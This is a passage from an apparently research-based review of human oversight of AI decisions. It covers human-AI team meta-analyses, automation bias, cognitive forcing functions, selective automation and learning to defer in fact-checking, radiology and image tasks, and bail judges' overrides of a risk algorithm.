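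Hedges' g makes it possible to compare experiments that use different measures. It is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Across the experiments, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23, with a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07). The second comparison is the relevant one for an organisation that is free to use either alone. An organisation that must keep a person in charge, for legal or ethical reasons, may care more about the first.

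When people were better than the AI, the two together beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

One experiment in the analysis shows this contrast particularly well because it used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which is worse than the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 AI errors. Since the AI was equally accurate in both tasks, the difference must come from how well people told its right answers from its wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when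 to trust the AI.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the combination did worse than the better party alone (g = −0.27). When they created open-ended content, such as text or images, it did slightly better (g = 0.19), though this estimate rests on only 34 results and is not significantly different from zero. The difference between the two types of task is significant. Most of the automated decisions discussed so far, such as whether to grant parole, are choices from a fixed set of options.

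Newer AI systems have not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outlying experiments). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check, so some errors may remain. The analysis covers any task that people and generative AI performed together, so it is less direct evidence about reviewing a system's decisions.

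### Whether people can judge the algorithm and themselves

To correct errors selectively, a reviewer needs some idea of how good she and the system are. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people can judge this. They asked 1,156 people to estimate the chance that a defendant released before trial would be arrested again or fail to appear in court, and 732 people to estimate the chance that a borrower would default. Each person judged 40 real cases. Some worked alone, and others saw the prediction of a statistical risk assessment in one of several formats.

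Green and Chen scored each estimate as 1 minus the squared error, so higher scores are better.

| Who made the prediction | Average score, defendants | Average score, borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People shown the algorithm's prediction | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People who judged first, then saw it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| People shown it, then told each outcome | 0.751 | 0.779 |
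| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Every group that had the algorithm's help did worse than the algorithm alone. Groups that matched its prediction more often tended to have higher average scores, though for borrowers this pattern fell just short of statistical significance.

Afterwards, participants rated how confident they were in their decisions and how accurate the algorithm was. More confident participants did not do significantly better in any of the ten combinations of five formats and two settings, and they did worse in two. People who had seen the algorithm do well on their 40 cases never rated it as significantly more accurate, and in three combinations they rated it as less accurate. People relied more on the algorithm's better predictions in only one combination, and relied on them less in three.

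Parts of this test were almost impossible to pass. All participants saw the same algorithm, and its performance varied only because they received different cases. Most never learned the outcomes, so they had little way of knowing how well it had done on their cases. A prediction of 30% can also be reasonable for a defendant who is later arrested, so even someone excellent at evaluating predictions might not know which ones would score badly. However, participants who learned each outcome were no better at judging the algorithm or themselves.

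Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, warn of an "empty cycle of oversight", in which organisations adopt algorithms to improve people's decisions and then ask the same people to oversee the algorithms. Average accuracy can also hide harm to particular groups. When the algorithm's prediction was higher than people's unaided estimate, people in the standard format gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. Asking people to make their own judgement first reduced this gap from 0.38 to 0.07.

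People in another experiment adjusted better to a system's quality. Solans, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System*, had more than 400 people play an online game about choosing where to drill for oil. Players relied more on the advice when it was more accurate, and showed neither algorithm aversion nor automation bias. They saw how much oil they had found after every choice, which probably made the quality of the advice easier to judge than a yes-or-no outcome would have. Their survey answers varied less with the system's accuracy than their behavior did, so asking reviewers how much they trust a system may understate how well they have adjusted to it.

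### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

Agudo and colleagues tested whether people catch more errors if they commit to their own judgment first. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness testimony in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. The assessments of a supposed AI system matched the testimony in the first two cases and contradicted it in the third. One group saw the AI's assessment and confirmed or changed it before giving their own judgment, while the other group gave their own judgment first.

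In the third case, where the AI was wrong, 66.2% of people who judged before seeing its answer were right, compared with 36.8% of those who gave their own judgment after seeing it. Seeing the answer first helped when the AI was right. In those two cases, 63.2% of people who had seen the answer judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen it.

These comparisons show that the AI's answer influences people, but they don't show that judging first improves the final decision. After seeing the AI's wrong answer, 43.2% of those who had judged first corrected it, compared with 34.2% of those who saw the AI's answer first, a difference that was not statistically significant. At least 17 of the 49 people who had first judged the case correctly gave up their answer when the AI contradicted it.

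Of the 150 participants, 25 ended up with the AI's wrong answer, 58 with the right one, and 67 with "medium". A court that counted only how often reviewers rejected the AI's answer would find a success rate of 83%, although only 39% of reviewers corrected it.

The second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer testimony and asked people for their own judgment of the probability of guilt, from 0 to 100. When the testimony pointed to innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people rated the probability at 18 if they had not yet seen the AI's assessment and at 28 if they had. Again, this difference did not appear in the decisions they made while seeing the AI's answer. About 31% of those who judged first decided correctly in all three cases the AI got wrong, compared with 30% of the others.

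Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person decides, the AI gives a second opinion to catch human errors, and another person or a committee settles disagreements. They did not test this arrangement, and it would cost more because every case would need a full human judgment.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees, explains why people who saw the AI's answer first gave judgments closer to it. But it can't explain why people who had reached the right answer before seeing the AI's then moved away from it. They may have treated the AI's answer as additional evidence. The AI had been right in both earlier cases, so moving to "medium" was not obviously unreasonable.

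Reviewers may also accept wrong suggestions to save effort. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check AI suggestions for greenhouse gas emissions taken from tables in company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. An interface that lets reviewers approve with one click but requires a reason for every change may discourage overrides in the same way. Requiring a reason can also prevent careless changes, so whether it helps depends on how often the reviewers' changes are right.

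In this experiment, people who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate overall than people with favourable attitudes to it. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics did. Beck and colleagues had measured these attitudes in a separate survey a week earlier, so the task is less likely to have shaped the answers. However, they did not assign attitudes at random, so making reviewers more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

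Human review is also less likely to improve accuracy when errors are rare. Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer reverses half of its wrong outputs and only 5% of its right ones. She corrects 5 errors but introduces about 50, so roughly nine in ten of her changes are wrong. Early experience can also mislead reviewers. Beck and colleagues cite research by Nourani and others in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. When a system rarely fails, reviewers will usually see its strengths first.

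Finally, a reviewer may have no information that would reveal the error, in which case more effort would not help. This could explain why Sele and Chugunova's participants missed the largest errors.

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate some of these failures. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four all used experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the decision. Experts who know the work and are accountable for mistakes should therefore do better than the participants in these experiments, although their overrides in practice have a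 mixed record.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Asking people to judge each case before seeing the algorithm's prediction produced the best results of any format in Green and Chen's experiment, raising scores by 0.008 for defendants and 0.011 for borrowers compared with simply showing the prediction. Part of this gain apparently came from what people had learned from the algorithm's predictions for earlier cases, because even their initial judgments scored higher than those of people who worked alone. Agudo and colleagues found that judging first had no significant benefit for final decisions when the AI was wrong. Neither team measured whether people would choose to work this way.

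People who judge first may also keep their own answer when the advice is good. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi in which people predicted whether defendants would reoffend and then saw a computer program's prediction. The participants changed their predictions in only a minority of cases.

Judging first is one example of a "cognitive forcing function", a step that interrupts quick decisions and makes people think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 online participants. They looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Those in the forcing groups saw the suggestion only after answering themselves,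 waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button, depending on the group.

The table shows how often people found the right ingredient and how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that they would like to use the system frequently. The figures for cases where the AI was right are estimates calculated from the other two accuracy columns.

| Arrangement | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right | Right overall | Would use frequently |
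|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% | 3.13 |
| Immediate suggestion and explanation | 8% | 72% | 56% | 3.78 |
| Forced reflection | 27% | 67% | 57% | 3.62 |

Forced reflection more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but it did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Losses on the AI's right answers seem to have roughly cancelled the gains on its wrong ones. Both groups with AI were also much less accurate than the AI alone, which would have scored 75%. Some people in the group that had to click may never have looked at the suggestion, which would reduce their reliance on it without making them think harder about it.

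Buçinca and colleagues conclude that designs which reduce overreliance are less acceptable to users. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) repeats this conclusion and says that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. People rated the forcing designs significantly more complex, but their lower ratings for trust and willingness to use the system were not statistically significant. Comparing individuals gives better support, since those who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong, but this may mean only that people who like a system follow it more.

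Explanations have done little to help people catch errors. In the table above, people who saw a suggestion with an explanation corrected only 8% of the AI's mistakes. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment or in the 2024 meta-analysis, and in Bohlen and colleagues' bicycle experiment they made little difference to uptake. The 2026 meta-analysis did find that people gained more from AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations. But the same result would appear if explanations simply persuaded people to follow a good system.

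Feedback made the predictions of Green and Chen's participants worse. People who used the algorithm and learned the outcome of each case predicted defendants' risk no more accurately than people without the algorithm. After seeing whether a defendant got into trouble, many began to predict risks of 0% or 100%. The share of defendant predictions that matched the algorithm's fell from 43% on the first case to an average of 26% on the rest. A summary of many cases, such as the counsellor's record on her last 20 overrides, might avoid this problem, but Green and Chen did not test one.

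Paying for accuracy had no consistent effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Filling in the algorithm's prediction beforehand also made no significant difference to accuracy in Green and Chen's experiment, though it might be expected to encourage careless approval.

The clearest benefit of limiting changes is that people become more willing to use the system. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, letting people adjust a model within a limit raised uptake by more than 20 percentage points, and in their third study the adjusted results were about as accurate as the unchanged model's. A limit reduces the damage a reviewer can do but does not help her find errors.

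## Experiments that divide cases between machine and person

Even a reviewer whose changes are limited sees every case, including many where she is more likely to do harm than good. Selective automation tries to give her only the cases where she is likely to help. For yes-or-no decisions, what it adds depends on how many cases people receive and how well they do on them:

gain over full automation = share of cases passed to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − the system's accuracy on them)

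People can therefore be worse than the system on average and still improve the result, if the system passes on the right cases.

### A rule for dividing the cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) shows how to find these cases. Suppose someone has to classify statements as true or false. Let x be the AI's probability, after calibration, that a statement is true. Let V(x) be the chance that a person classifies the statement correctly when she sees x and can also look for evidence herself.

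Without a person, the best answer is "true" if x is above one half and "false" if it is below. That answer is right with a probability of x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should therefore decide alone when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

and a person should decide the other cases. The table applies this rule to four values of x, using estimates of V(x) from the experiment described below.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI's answer | AI right | Person right | Who should decide |
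|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | False | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 0.50 | Either | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 0.57 | True | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | True | 81% | 79% | AI |

Out of 100 statements that the AI gives a 0.24 probability of being true, 24 are true, so calling all of them false gives 76 right answers. People who saw this probability and did their own research got about 73 right, so they would have done better by copying the AI. At 0.50, the AI's probability favors neither answer, and people's research raised accuracy from 50% to 62%.

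A person who reasoned perfectly from the AI's output would never do worse than the AI, so accuracy alone would give no reason to automate any cases. The argument for selective automation depends on the mistakes people make with that output and on the cost of their time.

V(x) also shows how much to tell people about the AI's assessment. Suppose half of the statements have an x of 0.24 and the other half 0.81. If people learn only the average, about 0.53, they get roughly 63% right. If they learn each statement's x, they get 73% of one half and 79% of the other right, or 76% overall. Full information helps whenever V(x) bends upwards like this. If people stopped making an effort once the AI seemed sure, as the theory of Athey and colleagues allows, V(x) could bend the other way, and vaguer advice would produce better decisions.

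### The fact-checking experiment

To estimate V(x), Agarwal and colleagues recruited 1,501 American adults online in July 2024. Each judged whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true, giving 45,030 judgments in total. Annotators had altered some of the statements to make them false, and about 65% were true. Participants could search the web, and they learned the right answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct classification and had a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of their stated probabilities.

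The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false, compared the probabilities it assigned to those two words, and calibrated the results. Every participant in this first stage saw the AI's probability and made the final decision.

Participants classified 73.5% of statements correctly, almost the same as the 73.3% the AI would have scored alone. But they did better than the AI where it was uncertain and worse where it was confident (x near 0 or 1). The rule therefore passes statements to people when x is between 0.33 and 0.69, which would be a little under half of the statements, and leaves the rest to the AI.

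Agarwal and colleagues used the estimated curve to predict the accuracy of several other arrangements. In September 2024, they tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each. They had fixed this plan in advance in their registration, *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), which they last amended on 30 August.

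| Arrangement | Accuracy expected from stage 1 | Accuracy in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selective automation, people see the AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation, people don't see it | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
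| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 73.3% |

The last row is the same in both columns because it doesn't depend on participants. Selective automation with advice beat full automation by 1.6 percentage points and human decisions with advice by 2.6, both statistically significant differences. Showing people the AI's probability for the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which was not significant. Those statements fall in the middle range, where V(x) is nearly flat, so people do about as well whatever number they see. When people decided on every statement, the AI's advice raised their accuracy by 3.5 points.

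The predictions for selective automation were very close, but part of this was guaranteed because the researchers calculated the accuracy of the automated statements from the AI's own probabilities. Participants saw only the statements passed to them. The arrangements in which people decided every statement were a harder test, and the predictions for those were off by 0.7 to 1.6 points.

With selective automation, people spent an average of 20 seconds per statement, counting automated statements as taking no time, compared with 45 seconds when they decided every statement with advice. An organisation that pays its reviewers might care more about this time saving than about 2.6 points of accuracy.

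Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the best possible combination of the AI's probability and the participant's stated probability would classify 75.3% of cases correctly. This was hardly better than selective automation, because people's judgments added almost nothing where the AI was confident.

### Why people did worse than the AI when it was confident

Participants were too sure of the evidence they found themselves. Of the statements they rated certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that weighting their own evidence properly would have raised participants' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while weighting the AI's probability properly would have raised it by only 0.1. This analysis was not preregistered, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way.

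If the estimate is right, persuading people to trust the AI more would address the wrong problem. A designer could instead exaggerate the AI's probabilities, for example by displaying 100% whenever the true figure is at least 75%. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would give 74.7% accuracy if people kept taking the displayed numbers at face value. Once people learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the accuracy with unexaggerated probabilities, because people could no longer tell a 75% case from a 99% case.

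People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when x was 0.5. This is partly sensible, since there is less to gain from checking a statement that is almost certainly true. Seeing the AI's probability had only a small effect on the quality of people's own evidence. It lowered the chance that this evidence pointed to the right answer by an estimated 2.7 percentage points for statements the AI rated as probably false (x below 0.25). Across all statements, the drop was 0.1 points and not distinguishable from zero. Reduced effort was therefore a much smaller problem in this task than overconfidence. Vaguer advice brought no clear gain, since people in the second stage did about as well with three probability levels as with exact probabilities.

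### When V(x) is a poor guide

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends on the AI's information only through x. People who see "70%" must be equally accurate whether the AI gave every such statement 70% or the figure is an average over statements it gave 50% and 90%. The method also assumes that the wording of the advice doesn't affect accuracy.

This fails if the same cases are easy for both the AI and the person, as when they always have identical evidence. If x is 0.5 because the evidence is uninformative, the person is right half the time. If the display shows 0.5 because it averages statements that the evidence shows to be true with others that it shows to be false, the person can tell them apart and is always right. V(0.5) would then have to be both 50% and 100%.

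The experiment had a mild version of this problem. People who decided everything without the AI scored 1.6 points higher than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also somewhat easier for them. The method therefore overestimated the gain from AI advice, predicting 6.2 points when the second stage found 3.5. Agarwal and colleagues argue that their choice of arrangement still holds despite this error, because people would still do at least as well with the AI's exact probability as with an average. The error could be larger where the person and the AI examine the same evidence, such as an X-ray.

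V(x) also differs between groups of people. Participants who did better on early statements had a different curve from the rest, although giving each group its own rule would have raised predicted accuracy by only about 0.3 points. The experiment's short length leaves a bigger uncertainty. The median participant finished the first stage in 44 minutes, so the experiment can't show how people perform after months of receiving only doubtful cases. They might get better at them, or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

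### What a better AI leaves for people to do

A designer who knows V(x) can estimate the effect of a new AI without another experiment, because only the distribution of x changes. Agarwal and colleagues did this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, using 5,000 of the statements.

| AI | AI decides everything | People decide everything with advice | Selective automation with advice | Share passed to people |
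|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With the best version of the newer model, people would still receive about one statement in seven, but the gain over full automation would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. Most of the statements they would receive lie near the edges of the range in which people do better, where they are only slightly more accurate than the AI. Passing 139 of 1,000 statements to people would produce about four more right answers. Participants took roughly 44 seconds per statement, so each extra right answer would take about 25 minutes of work, compared with about 15 minutes with GPT-4o.

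Letting people decide everything becomes worse than full automation as the AI improves. It is slightly better with GPT-4o, but 3.4 points worse with the newer model and web search.

These figures are predictions, and they may overstate even the small remaining gain. The estimate of V(x) comes from people who could search the web when the AI could not. If an AI has searched the web and still gives a statement a 50% chance of being true, a person who runs the same search may not do much better than chance. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the answer key. That sample is small, but it suggests that the model's real accuracy is higher than 86.4%, and the label errors make it harder to tell how often people beat the model.

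### Radiologists who know things the AI does not

People are more likely to add something when they have information the AI lacks. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023). The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and estimated the probability of various abnormalities. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both. The AI was trained on more than 200,000 X-rays but had no access to clinical histories.

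The researchers had no certain diagnoses to compare against, so they used the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Clinical history improved the radiologists' assessments, which shows that they had useful information the AI lacked. AI predictions did not improve the assessments on average, because they helped when the AI was confident or the radiologist was unsure, but made them worse when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident.

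The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions but gave them too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came partly from the same X-ray. In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight can't make its advice harmful by itself, because even a small movement towards good information helps, but neglecting the overlap can. Amin and colleagues describe this neglect in theory, and the experiment found it among professionals.

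The fact-checking paper compares the two groups using a simple formula for how people combine evidence:

log odds of final judgment = b × log odds from the AI + c × log odds from own evidence

The odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the two sources are independent and half of all cases are positive, b and c should both be 1. The estimates were 0.8 and 1.6 for the online fact-checkers, and 0.26 and 0.87 for the radiologists.

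Suppose the AI gives a probability of 80% and the person's own evidence alone suggests 30%. The correct combination is 63%, so the answer should be "yes". The fact-checkers' weights give 44% and the radiologists' give 41%, so both groups would answer "no". The fact-checkers would go wrong mainly by overrating their own evidence, and the radiologists by underrating the AI's. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it, but two experiments with such different tasks can't establish this.

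In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should decide each case, weighing the harm from diagnostic errors against the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI assistance, though many more would if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own assessment.

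Seeing the AI's assessment of an uncertain case made almost no difference to how the fact-checkers performed in one experiment, and made the radiologists perform worse in the other. A designer who divides cases in this way could therefore start by withholding the assessment, and show it only if it helps in a test.

### Systems that learn when to hand over a case

The rule based on V(x) uses a single number, so it treats all statements with the same x alike. Computer scientists have developed a more flexible approach called learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier that predicts the answer together with a "rejector" that determines whether to pass the case to an expert. The training data include the expert's decisions, so the rejector can learn which kinds of cases the expert handles well. A system might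 learn, for instance, that a counsellor is good at judging students who have changed schools, and pass those students to her even when the model's forecast seems fairly certain.

Formally, the system treats "pass it to the expert" as one more possible answer. A wrong prediction costs 1. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), handing over a case costs

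α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if she is right) + β

where β is the cost of consulting her. Suppose α is 1, β is 0.05, and the expert is wrong on 20% of cases of a certain kind. Passing on such a case then costs 0.25 on average. The system should hand it over if its own chance of error is 30%, but keep it if that chance is 22%, even though the expert is slightly more accurate.

A computer can't easily minimise the number of errors directly, because a small adjustment to the system usually leaves that number unchanged, so there is no way to tell which direction to adjust in. Mozannar and Sontag's main contribution is a smoother substitute that a computer can minimise. They prove that the substitute is consistent, meaning roughly that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimising it leads to the best division of cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*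 (2026) cites later work on versions for several experts and for controlling how much work each one gets.

The standard version of the problem assumes that an expert's answer to a case doesn't depend on which other cases the system sends her. The fact-checking paper challenges this assumption. Suppose the AI decides every statement it rates above 58% and passes on the others. People who know this will realise that the statements they receive are false more often than usual, and will judge them differently. Agarwal and colleagues predict that these people would be right 65.3% of the time, while a method that treats their behaviour as fixed predicts 61.2%.

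They tested a similar prediction, though not that arrangement itself. When participants saw one of three probability levels, they were right 73% of the time at the lowest level and 78% at the highest. V(x) had predicted 73% and 79%, while estimates based on people working without the AI were 61% and 74%. A designer who uses learning to defer could avoid this error by collecting expert decisions under the arrangement she intends to use, but she would need new data whenever she changed the arrangement.

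### Whether the person or the AI should choose

In all of these designs, the system or its designer decides which cases people receive. An organisation could instead let its staff choose which cases to hand to the AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They asked 449 online workers to classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects. The workers chose from ten categories for each photograph and earned 5 cents for each correct answer. The AI, an image classifier from Google, classified 77 of the 100 correctly.

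One group classified every image. Another could delegate images to the AI, and earned 5 cents for each one the AI got right. Participants in this group knew the AI's overall accuracy but didn't see its answers, so they were handing over the decision rather than getting advice. In the reverse arrangement, the AI kept the images on which its confidence score was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and passed the rest to people.

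| Arrangement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People choose what to delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI passes uncertain images to people | 87.0% |

Being able to delegate did not significantly improve people's accuracy, and they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated instead, accuracy rose by 10 points, and only 3 of the 146 people paired with it lowered accuracy below the AI's own. The gain was much larger than in the fact-checking experiment because people and the AI struggled with different images. On average, at least one of them was right on about 90% of the images, so the AI's simple rule achieved most of what any division of the work could have.

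The researchers calculated the 87% from the answers of people who classified all 100 images, afterwards replacing those answers with the AI's wherever its confidence was high enough. People who knew they would receive only difficult images might have tried harder or grown tired of them. The result doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, since accuracy stayed above 84% for cut-offs from 65% to 81%.

People delegated badly because they couldn't tell which images they would get wrong. Among the easier images, they delegated the less obvious ones more often, as they should. But when fewer than 70% of people could classify an image, about 17% to 19% of participants delegated it, however difficult it was.

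A second experiment with 453 people tested whether a better delegation strategy would help. Participants rated their certainty about each image from 1 to 4. Some received advice to delegate every image they rated below 4, and for others the software delegated those images automatically. Compared with people without guidance, advice raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which was not statistically significant, and automatic delegation raised it by 2.7 points, which was barely significant. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

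Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", an awareness of what they know, but their data suggest that people have some of it. When participants without guidance answered themselves, they were right 43% of the time at the lowest level of certainty and 87% at the highest. A four-point certainty rating may be too coarse to divide the images well, whereas the AI's score could take any value and was accurate on average. The conclusion that designers should let the AI choose also depends on that accuracy, because a system that is confident when it is wrong would keep cases it should pass on.

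### Whether people would accept a divided system

The fact-checking and radiology experiments did not measure uptake, because participants could not decline the arrangement they were in. In the fact-checking experiment, participants never saw the statements that the AI decided. Fügener and colleagues measured a form of uptake by giving people a button to delegate individual images, and people used it sparingly. Because people delegated much more when told to, Fügener and colleagues see little sign of algorithm aversion. People seem to have kept images mainly because they thought they could classify them.

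Selective automation could lose its advantage if staff refuse it. In the second stage of the fact-checking experiment, it was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.3% when people made every decision with advice and 68.9% when they had no AI. If everyone accepts advice, but those who refuse selective automation work without any AI, then more than about 57% of people must accept selective automation for it to be more accurate overall than advice. In the experiments by Dietvorst and Bohlen and their colleagues, between 32% and 51% of people accepted a model they could not change when the alternative was their own forecasts. People might accept selective automation more readily because they would still decide the doubtful cases, or they might resent losing the easy ones. None of these experiments let people choose whether to accept selective automation.

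## Records of organisations whose staff can override

Most participants in these experiments were deciding about strangers for a small bonus. Judges, hiring managers and social services staff make decisions with real consequences, and they often know things about a case that no system has recorded. Records of their work can show whether these differences make their overrides more useful. The records are harder to interpret than experiments, because an experimenter knows the right answer to every case, while an organisation usually learns only the results of the decisions it made.

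### Why overrides are hard to judge from records

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants before trial, and 20 of them would miss a court date or commit an offence if released. A judge detains 15 of the 100, including 9 of those 20. The other 11 are among the 85 she releases, so the misconduct rate is 13%. Nobody can observe what the 15 detained defendants would have done if released. An analyst who assumes they would have behaved like the 85 will conclude that the algorithm alone would also have had a misconduct rate of 13%, rather than the true 20%, and that the judge's overrides achieved nothing.

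The same analyst would rate a bad judge too favourably against the algorithm. If only 1 of the 15 people she detained would have got into trouble, 19 of the 85 she released do so, or 22%. He would then put the algorithm at 22% too, although its true rate would still be 20%. His method always makes the judge and the algorithm look equally good, because he uses the judge's own results to estimate both.

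Comparing overridden cases with the rest doesn't solve the problem, because staff choose which cases to override. In the bail records described below, defendants whom judges released against the algorithm's advice were 14.8 percentage points more likely to get into trouble than those released in line with it. But the algorithm had already rated these defendants as riskier, so the difference doesn't show that the judges were wrong to release them. Judges may also override an algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people than its designers did, even if they would rank defendants' risk in the same way.

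An organisation can avoid these problems by letting overrides take effect only in randomly chosen cases. Retailers have run field experiments on overrides, but courts and child welfare agencies rarely can, so researchers have had to look for situations that were already partly random.

### Bail judges who did worse than the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 bail cases heard by 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant from 1 to 6 for the risk of failing to appear in court and for the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detaining anyone who scored 6 for new arrest, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

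The court rotates judges through shifts, so which judge hears a case is close to random once the researchers account for the time and shift. The judges see similar defendants, but some release about 70% of them and others more than 95%. Misconduct can be observed only among defendants who are released, so Angelova and colleagues had to estimate what the rate would be if everyone were released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimate of 14.7%. They repeated the calculation for defendants below each risk score to estimate the misconduct rate under the algorithm at any release rate. This let them compare each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people.

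Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had released people at the same rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. The 90% figure also appears in the version published in 2025.

The overall figures show that the judges chose poorly. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, or 13.2 of every 100 defendants. If everyone had been released, the figure would have been about 14.7. Detaining 17 of every 100 defendants therefore prevented only about 1.5 cases of misconduct, so the detained defendants were apparently less risky than the released ones. The 14.7 estimate has a margin of error of about 2 either way, so the number of cases prevented could be close to zero or as high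 as 3.5.

One reason may be that judges often set money bail, a sum that a defendant must pay to be released, so who goes free depends partly on who can pay. Judges who did worse than the algorithm used money bail more often, and their results were worse among defendants released this way.

The result depends on extending the line correctly. Angelova and colleagues also tried extending it only as far as the most lenient judge and making the best and worst possible assumptions about everyone else. They still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Without the random assignment of judges, the same records would have been compatible with any share of judges from 0% to 98%.

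By law, bail judges in this city may consider only the risk of misconduct, but some might care mainly about preventing serious crimes. Those judges could look unskilled on a measure that also counts missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

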